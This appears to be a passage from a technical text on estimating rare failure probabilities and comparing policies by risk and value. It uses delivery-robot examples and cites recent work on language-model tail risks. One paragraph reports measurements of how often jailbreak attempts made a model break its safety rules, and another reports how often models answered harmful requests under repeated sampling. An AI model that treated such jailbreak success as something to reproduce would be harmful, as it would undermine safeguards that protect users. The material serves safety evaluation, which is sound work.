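Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to the prompts. They measure wasteful rather than harmful behaviours, namely answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. Length is a convenient score because every answer has a length. With the same settings as in the example above, they start with 1,000 prompts and generate 900 new ones in each later stage. They estimated the probability of an overlong answer at 0.000335 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, using 3,700 prompts, and at 0.013 for GPT-5.4, using 1,900.

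Eshra and colleagues repeated the estimate five times in each of four settings, and every average fell within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from plain simulation. They don't claim that the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than the ones they checked. The prompts were also random strings of tokens, not messages from users, and some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100 when a different auxiliary model generated the strings. The estimates are therefore suitable for comparing models on the same strings, but not for predicting how often users will see such answers.

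Wang and colleagues also tested their method on attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, but the reference's own 95% range extended about 28% to either side, so this shows only that the estimates are compatible with the reference. The failures were also rare partly by assumption, because the attempts succeeded 5% to 25% of the time and Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in a thousand. The method also needs a correction factor fitted to labelled examples. When they kept the old factor for a new type of attack, the error rose to about 42%, and refitting the factor reduced it to 2.9%.

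Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers are bad. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. The ranking of two models reversed once each gave 1,000 answers per request. A test that records one answer per prompt can therefore be misleading about which model is safer.

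Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over answers. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They report matching the accuracy of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and can estimate probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 answers. They checked these estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, which contain only one harmful answer on average when the probability is 0.0001. The check is therefore weakest for the rarest behaviour, where the method is most useful. They also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so the topic of a request is a poor description of a starting state.

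Testing a method on much rarer events requires events whose probability can be calculated. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used simple ones, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in the output. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every step. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities until it first appears gives an estimate that is correct on average, even if the token never appears. This reference estimate had a relative error of about 1% for the rarest events, which had probabilities near one in a billion.

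The same method works for the delivery robot. Under policy 1, the tester adds 0.18 for every step on wet floor instead of recording whether the robot falls. The mean is still 0.072, but the variance drops from 0.067 to 0.011, so about a sixth as many episodes give the same precision. This requires knowing the probability of a fall at each step, which is rarely possible for a real catastrophe.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues used the reference only to check their method, importance sampling from a copy of the model with weights adjusted to make the event more likely. They tested more than 300 events on two small models. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error still averaged a factor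 of about 16. That may be accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but not to check a risk against a precise limit.

Their analysis of the variance explains the difficulty. A good copy has to produce the event often and make every way it can happen more likely by a similar factor. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate over a long answer. If the copy has learned only one way to produce the event, the weights in a sample can look even because the other ways are missing from it. The same problem arose in the example of the robot's lift, where there were far fewer possibilities.

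### Evaluation from another policy's log

Sometimes there is no simulator, only a log of another policy at work. If the old policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities, the tester can reweight its episodes. The weight of an episode is

Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t)/π_old(a_t | s_t)

where the product runs over all steps. The probabilities of the next states cancel, because the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. No model of the world is necessary.

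These weights can grow quickly with the length of an episode. Suppose the old policy picked one of two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the new policy always picks a particular one. On average, only one logged episode in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step, and it gets a weight of 1,024. The rest get zero. A log of a million episodes therefore contains about 977 useful ones. If the new policy's risk is 0.001, these contain about one failure on average and have a 38% chance of containing none. With 20 steps, the same log would contain about one useful episode.

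Fatal events make this worse, because people usually choose the old policy for being safe, so dangerous actions are rare or missing in its log. If the old policy is deterministic, the log contains no data on actions the policy never takes, and no weighting of the logged data can make up for that.

The tester can instead use the log to estimate the transition probabilities and then calculate the risk as for any other model. This makes much better use of the data because it combines steps from different episodes. But the estimated probability of a catastrophe still depends on the few catastrophes in the log. If 200 logged steps on wet floor include no fall, the fitted model assigns a probability of zero to falling there. Under the zero-failure rule, the probability could be as high as 0.015 per step. For a policy that spends 0.75 steps per episode on wet floor, as policy 2 does, the average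 risk could then be as high as about 0.011.

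## Comparing policies by risk and value

When 80% of episodes start on dry floor, policy 1 has an average value of 8.44 and an average risk of 0.072, and policy 2 has an average value of 8.29 and an average risk of 0.060. Policy 1 has a higher average value but is also riskier, so the operator needs a rule for weighing value against risk.

### Four decision rules

*Dominance* is the rule that requires the least judgement. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both risk and value and better on at least one. An operator can discard a dominated policy without deciding how bad a fall is, provided that risk and value cover everything that matters. In this case neither policy dominates the other. The available policies that no other available policy dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, and an operator needs one of the other rules to choose among them.

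An operator can set a risk bound ω and choose the policy with the highest value among those that meet it. The operator would choose policy 1 with a bound of 0.08 and policy 2 with a bound of 0.065, but no policy meets a bound of 0.05. For that case, *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* proposes choosing a policy with the lowest achievable risk and using value to break ties. The weakness of a bound is that it ignores differences in risk among the policies that meet it. With a bound of 0.08, the operator would keep policy 1 even if policy 2 had a value only 0.001 lower.

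*Lowest risk first* uses value only to break ties. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) uses a rule of this kind for problems where every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, and reaching one has infinite cost. Every policy's expected cost is then infinite, so expected cost can't rank them. The rule first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, and compares costs only between policies with the same probability. But exact ties are rare, so the rule may make an agent give up almost any amount of value for a negligible gain in safety.

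The last rule is *value minus a weight times risk*:

V(μ) − λ ρ(μ)

Here λ is the number of reward units the operator would give up to prevent one expected fatality. Policy 1's expected value is 0.15 higher and its risk is 0.012 higher, so policy 2 is better when λ exceeds 0.15/0.012 = 12.5.

*Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs* (Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich, 2018) proves that a policy that is best for a fixed weight is never dominated, and that shifting weight from value to risk either leaves the best policy's risk and value unchanged or lowers both. With a large enough λ, the weighted rule becomes the lowest-risk-first rule.

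In a small grid with one goal and two catastrophic states, they gradually shifted weight from value to risk. At first the risk fell with little effect on value, but moving the last tenth of the weight lowered the value sharply and hardly changed the risk. An operator who sees only the lowest-risk policy would not learn how much value they could keep by accepting a slightly higher risk.

### The price of a fatality

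The weight of 12.5 covers only part of the loss from a fall, because the value already includes the rest. In 1,000 episodes, policy 2 has 12 fewer falls than policy 1 and takes 450 more steps. The extra steps reduce the total value by 270 units, or 22.5 per fall prevented. Each prevented fall also adds 10 units, because the episode ends in a delivery instead, so the net loss is 12.5 units per fall prevented.

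Suppose the operator estimates the whole loss from a fall at 20 units, including the undelivered parcel. The correct weight is then 10, which favours policy 1. A weight of 20 would count the parcel twice and favour policy 2.

Many people object to assigning any numerical penalty to a fatal state that involves human deaths, which is one reason Geibel and Wysotzki prefer to bound the risk instead.

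The usual reply is that a bound on risk also implicitly weighs deaths against reward. In the earlier example, episodes start in A or B with equal probability, and a risky action is fatal with probability 0.1. The risky action earns 2 units more than the safe one in A and 5 more in B, which is 20 and 50 units per expected death. If the average risk can be at most 0.05, the best policy takes the risk in B and refuses it in A. Maximizing expected reward without the bound, but subtracting an amount between 20 and 50 units for each death, would lead to the same choices.

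One can also estimate the implied trade-offs between risk and value from published results. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies* tests an algorithm called RAlph on a small maze, where a robot collects gold and traps may destroy it. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes.

| Risk bound | Measured risk | Average payoff | Average payoff of surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
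| 0.10 | 0.094 | 46.8 | 53.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 52.4 | 70.0 |

Raising the risk bound from 0 to 0.10 gains roughly 70 units for each additional robot destroyed, and raising it from 0.10 to 0.25 gains roughly 55. A user who stops at 0.10 is willing to lose a robot for roughly 70 units but not for roughly 55.

The user never chose this exchange rate between value and risk. It depends on which policies are available, so the same bound implies a different rate in another maze. Defenders of the bound can offer this as a reply, but it is also a drawback. Suppose two plants have the same bound, and one gives up 20 units of value to prevent a death while the other gives up 50. Their owner could prevent the same number of deaths while giving up less value in total by allowing less risk at the first plant and more at the second. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who lives near each plant.

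Geibel and Wysotzki's own algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where ρ is the risk and ξ is a weight on the value V. With equal discount factors, this gives the same best policies as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering a fatal state. But the user only chooses a bound on the risk, and the algorithm searches for the weight that gives the highest value within that bound. An operator could also set a bound and then check how much value would be lost by reducing the risk slightly further.

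In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) reject any bound above zero on catastrophic failures. They argue that no amount of catastrophe is acceptable, and that a positive limit turns a safety requirement into a setting for engineers to tune. A bound of zero is workable only if some useful policy has zero risk. Neither of the robot's controllers does, so the bound would rule out both. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method approaches the lowest achievable number of safety violations, and the highest reward among policies with that number. When no policy has zero risk, their rule therefore amounts to minimising risk before considering reward.

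### When failing is cheap

The robot loses 10 units of value when it falls. If the operator judged the controllers only by the penalty of 0.6 per step, a fall at the first step would score the same as an immediate delivery.

In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a simulated delivery robot must, with probability 0.6, reach a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area. The standard method minimises expected energy use over all runs under this condition. Since a robot that stays near its starting point uses almost no energy, the resulting policy does not try to reach the target in some runs and takes a long, safe route in the others.

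Schmid and colleagues instead minimise the cost of successful runs. The table shows both policies on a map with a short but risky route to the target through a slit.

| Average cost of | Standard method | Counting successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| all runs | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| failed runs | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| successful runs | 16.23 | 14.31 |

The standard policy has a lower average cost over all runs, but only because the robot hardly leaves its starting point in some of them. Its successful deliveries have a higher cost than the other policy's.

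Ignoring failed runs would create another bad incentive, because a policy could exclude a high-cost run by making it fail. Schmid and colleagues avoid this by letting the calculation leave out high-cost runs whether or not they succeed. A run that is left out doesn't count towards the required 60% either, so making it fail has no benefit.

An average over successful runs can mislead in the opposite direction when used to compare policies with different risks. In the maze with the traps, raising the bound from 0 to 0.25 increases the average payoff by 12.4, but it increases the payoff of surviving runs by 30. The increase of 30 excludes the gold that robots failed to collect because they were destroyed. The value should leave out this loss only if the weight on risk already includes it.

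### Ranking reversals

The break-even weight of 12.5 applies only when 20% of episodes start on wet floor. If w is the share of wet starts, the average values are 8.8 − 1.8w for policy 1 and 8.375 − 0.425w for policy 2. They are equal at w = 17/55, or about 31%. The average risks are equal at w = 1/11, as calculated earlier.

| Share of wet starts | Risk, policy 1 | Risk, policy 2 | Value, policy 1 | Value, policy 2 | Policy 2 is better if λ is above |
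|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 8.710 | 8.354 | never better |
| 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 8.620 | 8.333 | about 290 |
| 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 8.440 | 8.290 | 12.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 8.260 | 8.248 | about 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.104 | 0.070 | 8.080 | 8.205 | always better |

Policy 1 dominates when the share is below 1/11, and policy 2 dominates when it is above 17/55. Between these shares, policy 1 has the higher value and policy 2 has the lower risk.

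The reversal happens because policy 1 has lower risk and higher expected value when the robot starts on dry floor, while policy 2 does when it starts on wet floor. A policy can therefore dominate on average without dominating from every start. With 5% wet starts, policy 1 dominates on average, but a robot that starts on wet floor is twice as likely to fall under policy 1 as under policy 2.

In the middle range, the break-even weight is very sensitive to the share of wet starts estimated from the log. If the 20% comes from 40 wet starts among 200 recorded episodes, a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 14% to 26%, and the break-even weight falls from about 38 to about 4 over that range. An operator who gives a fall a weight of 15 can't be sure which policy to choose, even if the risks and values from each floor are exact.

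### A policy that beats both

The operator can't combine the two finished controllers, but their manufacturer could build a new one that acts like policy 1 on dry floor and like policy 2 on wet floor. Its risks satisfy

ρ(dry) = 0.20 × ρ(wet)

ρ(wet) = 0.08 + 0.40 × ρ(dry)

which give 0.017 from dry floor and 0.087 from wet floor. The values are 9.04 and 8.22.

| Action on dry floor | Action on wet floor | Average risk | Average value |
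|---|---|---|---|
| policy 1 | policy 1 | 0.072 | 8.44 |
| policy 2 | policy 2 | 0.060 | 8.29 |
| policy 1 | policy 2 | 0.031 | 8.88 |
| policy 2 | policy 1 | 0.144 | 7.36 |

The new controller has lower risk and higher value than both originals from either starting floor, so it dominates them for every starting distribution. The original comparison could not show that such a controller existed, because dominance only ranks the policies being compared.

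One policy has the lowest risk from both floors because making one state safer can't make another more dangerous. The risk equation multiplies the risk of each next state by a probability, which is never negative. For example, replacing only policy 1's action on wet floor lowers the risk from wet floor. It also lowers the risk from dry floor, which is 0.20 times the risk from wet floor. If every episode ends, replacing actions until no state has a safer one gives a policy with the lowest possible risk from every start. The same argument works for value alone, and for value minus a fixed weight times risk if value and risk have the same discount factor.

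It fails when the goal is to find the policy with the highest value under a risk bound. For example, the new controller could have one more option on wet floor, a sprint that delivers with probability 0.90 and otherwise ends in a fall.

| Action on wet floor | Risk from dry floor | Risk from wet floor | Value from dry floor | Value from wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.017 | 0.087 | 9.04 | 8.22 |
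| sprint | 0.020 | 0.100 | 9.08 | 8.40 |

With a risk bound of 0.09, a robot that starts on dry floor should sprint if it reaches wet floor, since its total risk is only 0.020, but a robot that starts on wet floor must not sprint. As in the earlier example of the corridor with a shortcut, no stationary policy is best for both starting states.

The conflict disappears if the weight λ is fixed. Sprinting earns 14 units per additional fall from either floor, so it is better for both robots if λ is below 14 and worse for both if λ is above 14. The bound causes the conflict because each start would need a different weight to use up its allowance.

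### Searching for a policy under a bound

Geibel and Wysotzki tried their algorithm on a grid of 6 by 6 cells. The 11 cells along two adjacent edges are fatal. One goal is next to them, and the other is in the opposite corner. The agent chooses one of four directions, but with probability 0.21 it slips and moves in one of the other three. Reaching a goal earns 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and everything else earns 0. Every non-fatal cell has the same weight as a starting state, and the risk from each must be at most 0.13.

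The algorithm starts with ξ = 0, which makes it look for the policy with the lowest risk. If even that policy breaks the bound, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, it raises ξ in small steps and learns a new policy each time, until the risk from some starting state exceeds the bound.

The minimum-risk policy met the bound from every start and had an average value of 0.442. From some cells, it sent the agent to the distant goal even though the dangerous goal was nearer. The policy that maximised value had an average value of 0.46, but its risk was above 0.13 when starting from two cells next to the fatal edges. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that took some of the shorter routes and still met the bound from every start.

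The difference in value was only about 0.02, so the experiment illustrates the method better than it shows its benefits. Even without a penalty for entering fatal cells, the agent also had a reason to avoid them, because entering one ended the episode before the agent could reach a goal. Geibel and Wysotzki expected the algorithm to oscillate, since it discounted value but not risk. It settled anyway as the learning rate shrank, and a version that also discounted risk found the same policy.

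Geibel compared this approach with three others in 2006. In his main experiment, the risk was the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget, such as a battery's charge. He generated random MDPs in which actions with high rewards also tended to have high costs, and set the budget at a quarter of the highest possible total cost.

Each method has a parameter that shifts its policies towards value or safety. Geibel varied this parameter and plotted the results as a curve of value against violation probability. A curve is better if it covers a wide range and combines high values with low probabilities.

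| Method | How it handles the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LinMDP | solves a linear program with a limit on expected cost | best curves |
| WeiMDP | maximises a weighted sum of reward and cost | nearly as good |
| RecMDP | learns a recursive version of the constraint | acceptable, but less stable and with worse combinations |
| AugMDP | adds the cost so far to the state and penalises going over budget | much worse |

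AugMDP did badly because recording costs greatly increases the number of states, and because it has to round the costs to a limited number of levels. LinMDP needs a known model, whereas WeiMDP can learn from experience but takes more computation. Geibel judged the curves by eye and printed those for five of the 20 MDPs as favourable examples, so the ranking of the two best methods is less certain than AugMDP's poor performance.

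WeiMDP can miss the best deterministic policy within the risk bound, though it rarely did on these random problems. Suppose the only deterministic policies have risks of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 and values of 6, 7 and 10. Under a bound of 0.07, the middle policy is best. But no weight selects it, because the riskiest policy scores highest when λ is below 50 and the safest does when λ is above 50. A search over weights would therefore return the safest policy, with a value of 6.

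A linear program can mix policies, for example by choosing the riskiest policy with probability 5/8 and the safest otherwise, which gives a risk of 0.07 and a value of 8.5. Many users would still refuse to choose at random between a safe policy and a dangerous one. Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich, who work on controlling invasive species, restrict their method to deterministic policies because their stakeholders find randomised ones confusing and undesirable.

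### Recent frontiers in safe reinforcement learning

Wagner and colleagues compared 11 training methods on seven simulated robot tasks, aiming for zero violations. In one of the harder tasks, a car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table shows six of the methods. A violation doesn't end the episode, so "risk" is the share of episodes with at least one violation. The "safe reward" is the average return when those episodes count as zero.

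| Method | Risk | Safe reward | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 0.73 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.55 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.34 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| CPO | 0.18 | −0.73 | −0.89 |
| C-TRPO | 0.11 | −1.9 | −2.1 |

The decision rules lead to very different choices from this list. With a risk bound of 0.5, the choice is SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own method. Putting lowest risk first selects C-TRPO, which has the worst reward of all. The definition of value also matters, because SB-TRPO dominates PPO-Lagrangian when value is measured by safe reward but not when it is measured by ordinary reward. Safe reward already penalises unsafe episodes, so using it together with risk counts some of the harm twice.

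SB-TRPO has a setting that controls how strongly each training step favours safety. When Wagner and colleagues varied it, the resulting policies lay close to a straight line on a plot of reward against safety, so preventing one more unsafe episode reduced reward by about the same amount anywhere along the line. They also gave the other methods a looser cost limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe without earning substantially more reward, which suggests that most of the extra risk brought no benefit.

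Schmid and colleagues' frontier is far from straight. They raised the reward for safety in four steps on the map with the slit.

| Reward for success | Average cost of successful runs | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12.4 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 12.6 | 0.53 |
| 18 | 14.6 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 0.04 |

Between the last two rows, the robot switches from the slit to the longer way round, which lowers the probability of failure by 0.32 and raises the cost by about 2.4. A user who had seen only the third row, which meets a limit of 0.4, might not know that a moderate increase in cost would make the robot much safer.

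Some methods improve the whole frontier. *SHAPO* (2026) modifies existing training algorithms and reports a better frontier of return against cost for every starting value of the safety weight tested. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports that, on two tasks, its method had a higher probability of reaching the goal than two earlier methods and a violation probability of zero, while theirs was higher. When one method does better on both measures, we can rank it above the others without deciding how heavily to weigh a violation.

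Benchmarks have to turn a frontier into a ranking. In each environment, *CRAX* (2026) gives a win to the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. It separately reports how often each method stays below that limit. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning problems, first removes the dominated methods. It then scores the rest with weights between 0 and 1 and selects the method that wins over the largest part of this range.

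The range of α over which a policy wins depends on how risk and value are scaled. If the operator scores each of the delivery robot's two policies by αV − (1 − α)ρ, policy 1 wins whenever α is above 0.074, which is about 93% of the range. If the operator instead measures risk in falls per 1,000 episodes, the same policy wins only when α is above 0.988, or about 1% of the range, even though neither policy has changed.

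If the value combines several goals, such as speed and energy use, safety can be another objective or a constraint on the others. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a constraint and looks for the best trade-offs among policies that meet the safety limits. The paper calls these trade-offs the *safe Pareto front*.

### Telling two policies apart

If the risks of 0.072 and 0.060 come from simulation, the operator has to check that the difference isn't due to chance. With 1,000 episodes per policy, policy 2 would have more falls than policy 1 about one time in seven, even though it is safer.

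The standard formula for the number of episodes per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ρ₁(1 − ρ₁) + ρ₂(1 − ρ₂)] / (ρ₁ − ρ₂)²

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the average risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally risky policies to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a true difference of this size four times out of five. For the two controllers, n is about 6,700. If the risks were 0.00012 and 0.00010, which have the same ratio, n would be about 4.3 million.

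Confirming that policy 1 has the higher value takes about 4,700 episodes per policy, because the difference of 0.15 is small compared with the spread of returns. On the weighted score with λ = 50, policy 2 leads by 0.45, but confirming this takes about 17,000 episodes per policy because each fall changes the score by 50. With λ = 12.5 the scores are equal, so no number of episodes can show that either policy scores higher.

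Testing both policies from the same starting states removes some of the noise, because neither policy can then get more wet starts than the other. For the robot, this reduces the number of episodes needed by only about 2%, as most of the randomness comes after the start. The reduction is much larger if the start decides the outcome. Suppose one controller always crashes from 0.8% of starts, and another crashes from only seven eighths of those. The test needs about 117,000 episodes per controller with separate starts but only about 7,800 with shared starts, because only the starts where the outcomes differ affect the comparison, and all of these favour the second controller.

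Checking a policy against a risk bound requires a separate test, because an estimate just below the bound doesn't prove that the true risk is below it. In the maze, RAlph had a measured risk of 0.094 under a bound of 0.10. With 1,000 episodes, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.109, so the true risk may well exceed the bound. Alkaee Taleghan and Dietterich accept a policy only if the upper confidence limit on its risk meets the bound, and reject it only if the lower limit exceeds the bound. If neither condition holds, more data is needed.

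Picking the best of many policies by their test results makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose an engineer tests 20 controllers, each with a true risk of 0.060, for 1,000 episodes each. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be around 0.046. If the bound is 0.05, there is an almost 90% chance that at least one controller will appear to meet it. The engineer should run the winner again on fresh episodes and report only the new result. The same applies when someone tries many weights and keeps the most valuable policy that seems to meet the bound, or picks the best version from a training run, as Uesato and colleagues did with their humanoid.

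Comparing training methods also requires several trained policies from each, because the same method can produce good and bad policies in different runs. Wagner and colleagues trained five policies with each method. For FOCOPS on the car task, the safe reward of 1.6 had a standard deviation of 2.3 across these runs, so its lead of 0.2 over SB-TRPO could easily be chance. Testing a single policy for a million more episodes would measure that policy precisely but wouldn't make the comparison between methods more reliable.
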